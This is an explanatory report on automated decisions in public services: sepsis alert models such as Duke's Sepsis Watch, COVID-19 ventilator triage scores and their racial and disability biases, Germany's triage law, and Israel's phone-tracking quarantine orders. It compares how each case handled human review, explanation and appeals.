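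The evidence for machine-learning alerts is thinner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial at one centre in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with about 60% without them. The gain in speed is useful, but it does not show that more patients survived.

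The 2026 systematic review that criticised the TREWS study found only non-randomised studies of AI models' effect on survival. The better of them compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced a deep-learning model and found a relative fall of 17%. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports an absolute fall of 1.9 points from what appears to be the same study. The before-and-after comparison allowed for existing trends, which matters a good deal in this field. *Digital innovation in healthcare* reports that mortality in English hospital trusts fell after every digital sepsis tool was introduced, but after adjustment for earlier trends the fall was significant in only two trusts out of three.

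Alerts probably get some patients treated sooner. It is much less certain whether they save many lives, and there is no good evidence yet that a complex model saves more lives than a rule based on three signs.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Earlier automatic warnings for patients who were getting worse wore out the staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina and did not improve outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital then launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, with a new model and a nurse whose job included checking the model's output.

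The model is a neural network that updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the model's developers used 42,000 hospital encounters and designed it to predict sepsis within the next four hours. Its output does not show why a patient's risk is high. Duke's clinical leaders accepted this in exchange for better accuracy, because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them.

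A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which looks after patients who suddenly get worse, watches the results on a tablet. A red card marks a patient at high risk, and a black card marks one who already meets the criteria for sepsis. For each of these patients, the nurse reviews the chart and phones the emergency physician. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the physician has independently confirmed the need.

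This spares the physician frequent pop-ups and limits the workload. When setting the threshold, the team aimed for at most four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice, about 7 patients a day were at high risk and 14 met the criteria, so the nurse on each 12-hour shift had about ten to review. By comparison, the figures for Epic's second version at Michigan imply about 50 newly flagged patients a day.

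Duke also tested the system on its own patients before relying on it. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports a validation of the model. The system then ran on live data for three months without affecting care, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. Staff received a one-page handout describing the system, and the nurses who would use it received training.

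Good test results alone did not persuade the staff. Sendak and colleagues found that hospital leaders cared about the statistics, while frontline clinicians wanted to hear about individual patients. Staff also trusted the system because colleagues who had helped design it recommended it as a home-grown tool. The team never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations. Avoiding the term may have made the system easier to accept, but anyone expected to catch a model's mistakes should know what kind of tool it is.

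Trust in the system also does not prove that it helps patients. The 2020 paper reports no survival or treatment results from after the launch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with better treatment and cites 62% of patients receiving antibiotics on time, but that figure predates the system.

### Can testing replace an explanation?

Duke's approach implies that a hospital does not need to explain each alert if it has tested the model well and put a named person in charge of checking it. This argument is fairly strong for sepsis, because an alert only prompts a nurse to look at a patient. The nurse can then check the patient's breathing, blood pressure and test results directly, and an explanation would mostly repeat facts from the same chart. Copenhagen's dispatchers could not examine the patient, so a good test record helped them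 much less.

But a test record only describes alerts on average. If one alert in five is true, the nurse knows that most are false but not which ones. An explanation can help to tell them apart, especially when a single wrong entry has raised the score. It could also show whether the score reflects anything the staff had not already noticed. Duke's model, like Epic's first, uses antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, so a high score may only reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. The nurse can see those orders in the chart but cannot tell how much they contributed to the score.

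Tests also miss some errors. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that both the staff and the model missed did not count as a miss. Explaining each alert would not reveal these cases either, because they produce no alert. The second version of Duke's software at least keeps every emergency patient visible on the nurse's screen, whereas the first let staff hide a patient for 12 hours.

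A test result can also go out of date. Once staff act on alerts, their actions enter the records that will be used to train the next version of the model. Duke tracks daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs, which might reveal a resulting change, but Sendak and colleagues leave retraining to future work. Duke's tests are weak evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals, as the spread in Epic's results suggests. Researchers have since tested Duke's model on 205,005 encounters at another health system, Summa Health, which is the right way to find out whether it works elsewhere.

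Sepsis Watch took Duke about 8,000 hours of paid work, not counting students and trainees, and it needs a nurse on every shift. A smaller hospital might buy the software but not assign a nurse to it. It would then have an unexplained model and nobody with time to check it, which is roughly what went wrong with many earlier alerts.

So testing and a dedicated reviewer can largely replace an explanation when staff are deciding whether to examine a patient. They would be a poor substitute if the software started antibiotics by itself, because nobody would check its output against the patient's condition before treatment began.

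The SCREEN trial gives a reason to question Duke's decision to trade explainability for accuracy. Anyone at the bedside can check the three signs in the SCREEN rule, so it needs no separate explanation, and it has better trial evidence than the neural networks. No trial here compared the two kinds of alert, so this does not prove that an explainable alert works better. But a hospital should ask for evidence that a more accurate model helps patients before giving up a rule that its staff can check.

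A patient or family would probably learn more from Duke's records than from a dismissed pop-up. When a physician confirms that a patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse writes a note in the medical record, and a database stores the risk scores. A reviewer could later establish when the score rose and when treatment began. If the family asked why the score had stayed low while the patient got worse, the hospital could show them the scores and the model's test results but could not explain why.

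## COVID-19: scoring rules for scarce ventilators

In the spring of 2020, many hospitals expected to have more COVID-19 patients in respiratory failure than ventilators. American plans for such shortages, called crisis standards of care, give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive rather than to those who arrive first. A patient who ranks too low for a ventilator will probably die, whereas a low rank in an emergency department usually means a longer wait.

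A written scoring rule was meant to make these choices quickly and in the same way for everyone. It also took them away from bedside doctors, who owe loyalty to their own patients and would have to live with having refused one of them a ventilator.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) sets out a scoring rule that the critical care physician Douglas White developed as a model for other hospitals. By late March 2020, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it or were adopting it, according to Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, an article from the university's affiliated hospital group. The rule is a points table on paper that anyone can read and use to work out a score, so the disputes have been about which factors it counts rather than how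 it works.

### From organ failure to a place in the queue

The rule starts from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a standard measure of how ill a patient is. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six things: oxygen in the blood, blood pressure, kidney function, liver function, platelets (which help blood to clot) and consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a higher risk of death.

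In the version of 3 April 2020, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy takes effect only if critical care is overwhelmed, or soon will be, and a regional authority has declared an emergency.
2. A patient gets 1 priority point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11 and 4 points for 12 or more.
3. A patient who would probably die within five years even after recovering from the acute illness gets 2 more points. If death is likely within one year, it is 4 more.
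4. The sum is the priority score, from 1 to 8, and the lowest scores come first. A hospital may use the raw scores or sort them into three bands: red (1 to 3), orange (4 to 5) and yellow (6 to 8).
5. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores or bands will get ventilators, based on how many machines are free and how many patients they expect.
6. If patients tie, the younger age group goes first (12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, over 75). Hospitals can also favour workers who are vital to the response. If the hospital uses bands, the raw score breaks any remaining tie, and after that a lottery does.
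7. Each patient on a ventilator gets a trial period, whose length depends on the disease. If others are waiting and the patient has become substantially worse, the triage team can withdraw the machine.

The policy does not exclude anyone from the queue for a ventilator in advance. Patients who do not get one still receive other care, and staff reassess them daily.

### Two patients and one ventilator

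Two hypothetical patients have severe pneumonia. Anna is 68 and was healthy until last week. Ben is 44 and has heart failure, and the triage officer expects him to live less than five years even if he recovers from the pneumonia.

| | Anna, 68 | Ben, 44 |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 7 (2 points) | 5 (1 point) |
| Life expectancy after recovery | Over five years (0 points) | Under five years (2 points) |
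| Priority score | 2 | 3 |
| Band | Red | Red |
| Age group | 61 to 75 | 41 to 60 |

If the hospital uses raw scores, Anna gets the ventilator. If it uses bands, the two are tied, and Ben gets it because he is younger. The policy calls both approaches reasonable and leaves the choice to each hospital. Bands have the sensible purpose of stopping a trivial difference in an untested score from determining who lives, but they also make age more important, because age breaks a tie before the raw score does.

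The result also depends on the edition. University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources*, in the version of 26 March 2020, listed example conditions, including a grade of heart failure that Ben might well have, which would have given him 2 points. Eight days later the list had been removed, and the triage officer had to estimate each patient's life expectancy individually. University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) dropped the five-year criterion and counts only death expected within a year. Ben would then score 1 if his estimated risk of dying in hospital were below 25%. If Anna's risk were 25% or higher, he would rank ahead of her however the hospital grouped the scores.

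### Who decides and who can appeal

A triage officer makes the choice, rather than Anna's or Ben's doctor. The officer, normally a critical care or emergency physician, scores every patient, ideally with help from a nurse and an administrator who keeps the records. Under the policy, the initial assessment should take place within 90 minutes, and the patient can have temporary breathing support in the meantime. The officer may not apply any principle from outside the document, so a person is in the loop but has little freedom to override the score. The officer exercises judgement mainly in estimating life expectancy. Shifts can last 13 hours, which is a long time to keep making those estimates accurately.

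The officer informs the treating doctor first, and they decide together who will tell the family. The policy suggests explaining which medical factors counted and that factors such as race or insurance did not. If the family asks, the treating doctor or the officer should be ready to go through the calculation. No hospital or dispatch centre could explain a score from Copenhagen's or Duke's software that fully.

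What the family can do with the explanation depends on whether the patient already has a ventilator:

| | First decision | Later withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | An error in the score or the tie-breaker | Anything except disagreement with the policy itself |
| Who hears the appeal | The triage team, which recalculates the score | A committee of at least three people, independent of the triage team and the treating team |
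| Time allowed | Immediate answer | Quick enough not to harm the patients waiting |

The University of Pittsburgh policy gives two reasons for the difference. The first decision happens under severe time pressure, whereas a withdrawal depends more on clinical judgement and may trouble people more. Another good reason is that delay endangers different people. A patient who appeals against withdrawal stays on the ventilator, so delay mainly endangers whoever is next in the queue, whereas a patient who appeals against a first refusal has only temporary support and may not survive a long hearing.

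Even so, the first appeal looks too narrow. A wrong refusal is as deadly as a wrong withdrawal, and the team that made the mistake also checks for it. Recalculation will catch a mistyped blood result, but it is less likely to catch a bad forecast. If the hospital uses raw scores and Ben would live six years, not the estimated four, his score should be 1 and he should get the ventilator. His family would have to argue that a doctor's estimate was an "error" in the calculation, and the policy is unclear on whether that counts. A second doctor could review the estimate by telephone within the 90 minutes.

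Dropping the list of conditions made this problem worse, because families can hardly check a prediction the way they could check whether a condition was on the list. The change was still probably right, because staff using a list are more likely to treat everyone with the same diagnosis alike.

The policy also provides for after-the-fact review. Under the 2020 version, the appeals committee was to check periodically whether the review process was fair and timely. Under the 2021 version, a team from outside the triage committee has the broader task of examining who received care and looking for disparities by race, income and disability.

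### Disability complaints

Patients could not appeal against the policy itself, but disability organisations could challenge such rules before anyone used them. They complained to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces federal anti-discrimination law.

Alabama had the crudest rules. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) describes a complaint alleging that the state's 2010 criteria allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Alabama had published new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on some state websites, and it was unclear whether they applied. The state agreed to remove them, to say publicly that they were not in effect, and not to use similar exclusions or age cut-offs in future.

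Pennsylvania's guidelines were closer to the Pittsburgh model. They gave lower priority to patients with listed conditions instead of excluding them. Advocates complained on 3 April 2020, and HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) announced the outcome 13 days later. The state removed the automatic penalties for particular disabilities, required individual assessments based on medical evidence, and ruled out judgements about a patient's quality of life or "worth".

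Utah went further in August. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the state stopped counting long-term life expectancy and dropped the rule that patients could lose priority because they would need a ventilator for longer. It also told hospitals not to take ventilators that disabled patients had brought from home, and it allowed adjustments to the survival score for patients whose disability would distort it. For example, someone who has never been able to speak can do badly on the test of consciousness, which includes speech, without being any closer to death.

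HHS closed all three cases without finding that a state had broken the law, so the cases did not settle what the law requires. But the changes came within weeks or months and protected every future patient in the state, which a bedside appeal could not have done. They were possible because the rules were public, and nobody could have brought the same complaint against a habit that doctors had never written down.

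### Does the score misjudge Black patients?

A survival score is fair in the way its designers intended only if patients with the same score are equally likely to survive. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested whether this holds for the SOFA score, using 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score. But among patients with scores below 6, who get the best rank under the Pittsburgh rule, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, the odds of death in this group were 35% lower for Black patients than for White patients.

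The kidney component seems to explain part of the gap. It relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have, on average, higher creatinine than White patients with equally good kidney function. The platelet component erred in the other direction, though less clearly.

To estimate the harm, Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA cut-off for Black patients until the Black and White patients who qualified had equal death rates, which took 2 extra points. In a severe shortage, when only the top group gets ventilators, the Pittsburgh thresholds would have wrongly excluded Black patients from that group in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of Black patients' stays. The figure would have been 9.0% under New York's more generous thresholds and 6.5% under Maryland's.

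The 15.6% is probably too high. The published counts imply that about 9% of the Black patients in those 2,601 stays died, compared with about 11% of White patients with the same scores of 6 or 7, so the score did overstate the Black patients' risk. But only 3.8% of the White patients in the top group died, and that average includes many who were barely ill. It is fairer to compare the Black patients with White patients just inside the cut-off, whose risk was higher than that average. Raising the cut-off until the averages match therefore moves up some Black patients who were sicker than those White patients.

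Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, compared SOFA with LAPS2, a severity score based largely on laboratory results. LAPS2 was more accurate, but both scores predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among White patients. In a simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients were wrongly denied the highest priority. Leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the error.

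These two studies do not settle the question for COVID-19, and Miller and colleagues' data predate the disease. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients at a Connecticut hospital system, found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more, which lowers a patient's priority by one point under the Pittsburgh rule. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients with COVID-19, but they were not significantly more likely to enter intensive care or die in hospital.

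### Attempts to repair the score

The 2021 University of Pittsburgh policy cites this research as a reason to move away from SOFA, and it names LAPS2 as an alternative. It also subtracts a point for patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods and another point for essential workers at high risk of infection, such as nurses, bus drivers and grocery clerks. Staff can look up a neighbourhood's level of deprivation from an address in less than a minute. The policy describes major legal and political barriers to using race itself.

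One point is a large correction, equal to a whole SOFA band, and could bring a patient with a score of 8 level with one who has a score of 5. But it corresponds poorly to the error that Miller and colleagues measured. A White patient in a deprived neighbourhood gets the point although SOFA does not overstate their risk in the same way, while a Black patient in a richer one gets nothing. The policy's other reason for the point is that poverty makes people sicker before they reach hospital. That argument is about justice, and would still apply if the score predicted better.

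Another proposal adds age to SOFA. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) covers 7,660 patients at 22 hospitals. In the group used to check the new score, 12.0% of Black patients died. SOFA alone had predicted 13.6%, and adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%. For Hispanic patients, adding age lowered the prediction from 13.2% to 11.9%, closer to the actual 8.9%.

Including age in a score may help partly because Black patients in intensive care tend to be younger, by almost eight years on average in Miller and colleagues' data. But it invites another complaint. HHS's *Civil Rights and COVID-19* advises against general statements that providers may use age distinctions, because each provider has to justify its own use of them. Pittsburgh's tie-breaker faces the same difficulty. The policy's justification is that younger people have had less chance to live through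 life's stages.

### Rules that hospitals hardly used

Despite this debate, hospitals seem to have used the scoring rules very rarely. In spring 2021, Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that no hospital had yet had to use its crisis standards. By that August, the introduction to *The potential impact of triage protocols* described many hospitals as operating under them. However, crisis standards cover much more than ventilators, so this does not mean that anyone lost a ventilator because of a score.

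Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from applying the rules to old records. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same patients. One placed 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other placed 8.9%, and the two groups contained substantially different people. Two hospitals in the same city can thus make opposite decisions about similar patients, even if each applies its own rule consistently. Patients in the lowest group had needed only two or three days of ventilation, so refusing each of them would have freed little ventilator time.

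Old records cannot show whether triage officers would have followed the score, whether families would have understood it, or whether a committee could have ruled in time. Hospitals may also have rationed care without formally activating their rules, by turning away transfers or discouraging admissions. In those cases, the family has no score to question and no way to appeal.

### Germany: two doctors and written reasons

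In December 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the legislature had failed in its duty to protect disabled people if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which required doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival, without regard to age, gender or disability. Two doctors had to agree on the decision, and the reasons had to be in writing.

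Having two doctors agree addresses the main weakness of Pittsburgh's first appeal. A second doctor considers the medical judgement before it takes effect, so the patient does not have to find a mistake afterwards. A court or the family can then examine the written reasons. However, the process takes up another experienced doctor's time when such doctors are scarce.

German law also differed on withdrawal. Section 5c forbade taking a ventilator from a patient who still needed it and giving it to someone with better prospects, which Pittsburgh's reassessment can allow. The ban removed the hardest appeals, but it favoured whoever arrived first. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German legal site, argued that it made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. That slightly overstates the effect, because two patients can still need the last free ventilator at the same time, but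 in a long shortage most ventilators would already be in use.

The doctors who challenged the law included two emergency and intensive care physicians from Bremerhaven, according to Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement from the regional medical chamber. The court declared section 5c void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises the ruling as finding that the section infringed health workers' occupational freedom. This summary is correct, but it is easy to misread as saying that the court found the safeguards too burdensome for doctors.

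The court overturned the law because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that such an interference with doctors' freedom may be permissible in principle. The federal parliament can make laws against the spread of infectious disease, but the court saw triage as dealing with the consequences of a pandemic. The vote was six to two, according to osna.fm, a regional news site. *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), a position paper by the federal and state disability commissioners, stresses that the court did not examine the substance of the rules.

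The result is awkward for the people the 2021 ruling was meant to protect. Another Verfassungsblog contributor complained that the court first told the federal legislature it had neglected its duty, then told it four years later that it lacked the power to make these rules. In *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the German Disability Council warns that a patient's protection may now depend on where they live. The commissioners want the 16 states to agree on uniform rules. The states could bring back the two-doctor requirement and written reasons, but doctors could then ask the court to decide whether such rules restrict them too much, a question it left open.

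## Israel: quarantine orders from phone-location data

Israel used phone tracking to send hundreds of thousands of people into quarantine. In March 2020, the government authorised the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace the contacts of COVID-19 patients with technology it had used against terrorists. The health ministry then texted those contacts an order to stay at home for two weeks. The order applied as soon as it arrived, so anyone who thought it was a mistake had to challenge it from home.

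The programme ran from 17 March to 8 June 2020, and again from 1 July until the Supreme Court restricted it in March 2021.

### From a positive test to a text message

Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) sets out the procedure:

1. A laboratory test confirms that someone has COVID-19.
2. The health ministry gives the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. It also texts the patient to say so.
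3. The Shin Bet works out where the patient went in the 14 days before the diagnosis and who was nearby.
4. It sends the ministry the patient's route and the name, identity number, phone number and date of birth of each contact, with the date and place of exposure.
5. The ministry texts the contacts, telling them to isolate at home and report this on its website.

A contact was someone who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes, according to *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, a 2020 audit by the State Comptroller of Israel. The government told the court that the process was largely automatic, and the procedure had no step for a person to check a match before the message went out. The Shin Bet checked random samples and looked into appeals, so most of the human oversight took place after the messages had gone out.

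### Why the software confused neighbours with contacts

Outsiders could not find out how accurate the tracking was. *נייר עמדה על הסמכת השב"כ לסייע במאמץ הלאומי לצמצום התפשטות נגיף הקורונה* (2020), a position paper sent to a parliamentary committee, complains that officials would discuss accuracy only in closed meetings. Using public information, it estimates that ordinary phone location is accurate to about 50 metres, and less accurate in poor conditions. A circle with a 50-metre radius covers 625 times the area of one with a two-metre radius.

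The Shin Bet's technology may have been better than that, but its reported mistakes suggest it still could not detect whether people were in the same room. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), a legal scholar's analysis, describes people flagged as close contacts although they were on different floors or in different flats. Privacy International's *Israel* gives the example of a food delivery, where a door separates the courier from the customer.

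The 15-minute condition should have excluded most couriers and passing cars, although a car stuck in traffic outside a patient's home might still have counted. It could not filter out neighbours who slept on either side of a wall. They were a few metres apart for eight hours, so the software could treat them as much closer contacts than two friends who had shared a quick lunch.

Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) reports that one man who sued the state had supposedly spent a night in the same room as a patient, but he said he had been asleep at home. Another man who sued lived in London. Poor location accuracy could explain the first order but not the second, which may have been issued because someone in Israel was using a phone registered to the man in London. The State Comptroller found a similar weakness in how patients' phones were identified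 and told the ministry to check which number each person tested had actually been using.

### From message to appeal

The message told recipients that they had been close to a confirmed carrier. People who ignored it could be heavily fined or jailed. The State Comptroller recommended rewording the message to reflect the location findings more precisely. The groups that challenged the programme in court complained that people could be confined without any reasons.

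The ministry had more information than that. The full version of the audit (State Comptroller of Israel, 2020) lists the time and place of the last exposure among the details that the Shin Bet could pass on. Giving the place might have identified the patient, but the time alone would have helped many recipients recognise a mistake, or remember a meeting and accept the order.

Privacy International reports that thousands of people had no right of appeal in the programme's early phase. By July, people who received quarantine orders could call a ministry hotline. But when the tracking restarted, so many people called to ask how they had been exposed that the ministry's phone system crashed, according to Shindman's *Israel’s corona tracking in chaos as healthy people ordered into quarantine*.

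A law that came into force on 21 July gave everyone who received a message the right to have the data re-examined. *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), the Supreme Court of Israel's later judgment on that law, describes how the ministry could ask the Shin Bet to check the match again and, if it rejected the appeal, had to give reasons within 24 hours of the application. The person had to stay in isolation until the answer came, whereas a patient appealing against the withdrawal of a ventilator under Pittsburgh's policy would have kept it during the appeal.

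How long a wrongly quarantined person stayed home therefore depended on the speed of the appeal. Without an appeal, they could lose two weeks. If the ministry answered within a day, they lost that day plus the time it took to get through to the hotline. The 24 hours began only when they applied, so an overloaded hotline could keep people at home longer without the ministry missing its deadline. The official counts of appeals do not include how long callers waited.

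### What the appeal figures show

The most detailed figures cover the first week after the July restart. A ministry official gave them to the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, and The Jerusalem Post reported them in *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*. The State Comptroller published totals up to 3 August 2020, and an Associated Press report in Arab News gives the ministry's figures for roughly the second half of the year.

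| Period | Source | People affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week after the July 2020 restart | Health ministry | 70,949 received messages | About a third appealed; the ministry released 54% of those, close to 12,000 people |
| March to 3 August 2020 | State Comptroller | 499,577 contacts located | 17,719 confirmed ill |
| July 2020 to about the end of the year | Health ministry | 950,000 quarantined | 46,000 infected |

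The 54% is the share of appeals that succeeded. The error rate for all orders was probably lower, because people who remembered meeting the patient had little reason to appeal.

The 12,000 people released were about 17% of everyone who received a message that week. This would be the error rate if everyone with a mistaken order had appealed and won. The true rate was probably between 17% and 54%, since some people with a good case must have failed to get through or decided that an appeal was not worth the trouble. It could also have been below 17%, because the ministry may have released some people who had been exposed.

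Estimates for the whole programme vary just as widely. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, estimated that at least 100,000 people had been wrongly quarantined. In a press release, the institute put the error rate at 12% and also blamed poor location accuracy inside buildings. If the first week's 17% error rate had applied to all 950,000 people, about 160,000 orders would have been wrong.

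All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* puts the number of errors at about 400,000 and attributes the figure to the Supreme Court. This figure needs more caution because it may treat the results of appeals as the error rate for everyone. The Verfassungsblog analysis says that about 40% of messages proved unjustified "upon examination", which may refer only to messages that someone had contested. Applying 40% to all 950,000 people gives 380,000, which is close to the 400,000 reported.

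### Infections found and the orders needed to find them

The government's best argument for phone tracking was speed. It told the court that interviews with patients began three to seven hours after a positive test, and that the interview process could take another four to 12 hours. Some patients refused to cooperate, and others could not remember everyone they had met in two weeks. Phone tracking avoided both problems, and it could also find strangers whom a patient could not have named.

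The phone tracking found many infected people. Nearly 30% of the patients whose details the Shin Bet received up to August 2020 were people it had already located as contacts. Deputy health minister Yoav Kisch later claimed the tracking had saved 500 lives, according to AFP.

The claim that 500 lives were saved is hard to test. The crude death rate implied by the court's April 2020 ruling was about 200 deaths in 15,000 cases. At that rate, saving 500 lives would mean preventing about 37,500 infections, nearly one for each of the 46,000 infected people found in the second half of the year. That is possible only if most of them would otherwise have kept meeting people.

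Many of these people would probably have been found without phone tracking. A Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News cites the intelligence ministry's figure that tracking alone accounted for 7% of case detections as of December 2020. This figure is a better measure of the programme's contribution than the 30%, which also includes people whom questioning could have found, such as a patient's family.

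Critics focused on the yield, the share of quarantined contacts who turned out to be infected. The State Comptroller put it at 3.5% for phone tracking and about 24% for questioning. The Shin Bet replied that its yield had risen to 4.6%, and the ministry calculated 7.3% for the second period after adjusting for relatives and duplicates.

A low yield means that many people had to stay at home for each infection found, whether or not the software had located them correctly. It does not mean that all the other orders were mistakes, because most people who spend 15 minutes near a patient do not catch the disease. Questioning patients also tends to find relatives, who are at higher risk than someone at the next table in a café.

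Phone tracking did much better in the ministry's later figures, with a yield of 4.8%, compared with 7% for questioning, which had sent some 900,000 people into quarantine and found 63,000 infections. The yield from questioning was much lower than in the audit, perhaps because investigators had started listing more casual contacts or because the ministry had counted differently. Shwartz Altshuler disputed the figures and thought the Shin Bet had found far fewer infected people than the investigators had.

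### Would checking first have been better?

About 5% of the people ordered into quarantine were infected. If the ministry had held the orders for six hours while staff checked them, then for every 100 orders, about five infected people would each have had six more hours to meet others. Sending the orders at once avoided that but, if the first week was typical, confined at least 17 people in every 100 by mistake. Those 17 would lose a total of 17 days if appeals were answered within 24 hours, and up to 34 weeks if there were no appeals.

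Sending the order first was therefore defensible as long as appeals were fast, but much harder to justify in the early phase, when people had no right to appeal.

The ministry could also have sent the message immediately and phoned every recipient the same day, without waiting for complaints. In the first week of July, it sent about 10,000 messages a day. At ten minutes a call, phoning everyone would have taken around 210 people working eight-hour shifts. That would have been hard to staff in the summer, but by October the ministry had about 3,000 investigators. Callers would have had to rely partly on what people told them, and someone about to lose two weeks' pay has a reason to deny a meeting. But the calls would have reached the two-thirds of recipients who never appealed, and could have identified neighbours who had been flagged by mistake by asking where they had been.

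### The 2020 ruling: an emergency power weakens with time

In April 2020, the court held that the government could use the Shin Bet outside its normal security work only against a "severe, imminent danger" to the country's residents or system of government. The pandemic met this test in March. But the danger also had to leave no time to develop a better alternative, which becomes harder to argue as the weeks pass.

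The court therefore required the government to get a temporary law through parliament if it wanted to continue after 30 April, and allowed a few weeks' grace to pass it. The government objected that a law might make an exceptional power permanent, so the court required the law to have an expiry date. The court also pointed to a separate bill that would have let police use phone locations to enforce quarantine. The government had dropped that bill after four committee meetings with outside experts.

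The judges accepted that the Shin Bet had to keep its methods secret, but thought the government should consider telling people more about how it collected the data. They also gave journalists special protection, because phone tracking could expose their sources. A journalist who tested positive could refuse to have their details sent to the Shin Bet and had 24 hours to ask a court to block the transfer. Everyone else who tested positive had their details sent without their consent. The exception for journalists was easy to make because Israel had only about 5,000 accredited journalists.

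### The 2021 ruling: tracking only when a patient refuses to help

As safeguards, the law that parliament passed in July 2020 limited each authorisation to 21 days and required the government to be satisfied first that there was no suitable alternative. But the government kept renewing the authorisation, and by February 2021 it had made 12 declarations without a break in the tracking.

In October 2020, the government's privacy authority advised limiting the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with investigators. The government refused, and later argued in court that the public might see tracking only those patients as law enforcement by the Shin Bet. This argument is weak because it justifies tracking every patient to keep the uncooperative ones from feeling singled out.

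On 1 March 2021, six of the seven judges left the law in place but ruled that the government had used it too broadly. From 14 March, the government needed clear criteria for using the tracking and could use it only when a patient refused to give information about their contacts or movements. The court cited the larger number of investigators and the vaccination campaign, and several judges stressed the mistaken orders. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* reports that use of the tracking had already fallen from 40–60% of the time to 10%.

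Several judges also criticised the government for doing too little to develop alternatives. The ministry's voluntary contact-tracing app had only about 900,000 users in August 2020, in a country with 5.6 million smartphones, and in one week more people removed it than installed it. The government replied that such apps had failed everywhere. That may be true, but the ministry also had less reason to persuade people to install the app because it could already track phones without consent.

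The government revived the tracking in November 2021 for the Omicron variant. *Israeli rights groups petition Supreme Court over Omicron phone tracking* (Saban, 2021) reports that rights groups petitioned the court again. The State Comptroller also objected, telling Ynet that many people had isolated unnecessarily the first time. The government ended the tracking within days of approving it (*Phone tracking by Shin Bet to end tonight*, All Israel News).

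## Earthquake and flood alerts: sending at once or waiting for approval

Earthquake agencies let software send alerts without human approval because the shaking arrives within seconds or not at all. An appeal would come too late to help, whereas a person given a mistaken quarantine order in Israel, where orders also took effect before anyone had checked them, could appeal and get back part of the two weeks. A flood may allow minutes or hours, and flood warnings often wait for an official's approval. In Valencia in 2024 and Kerr County, Texas, in 2025, warnings that needed local approval went out after the water had arrived.

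### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 km a second and usually do little damage. S-waves follow at about 3.5 km a second and shake buildings much harder. Phone messages arrive almost instantly, so when sensors near the source detect the P-wave, an alert can give people further away time to take cover before the S-wave arrives.

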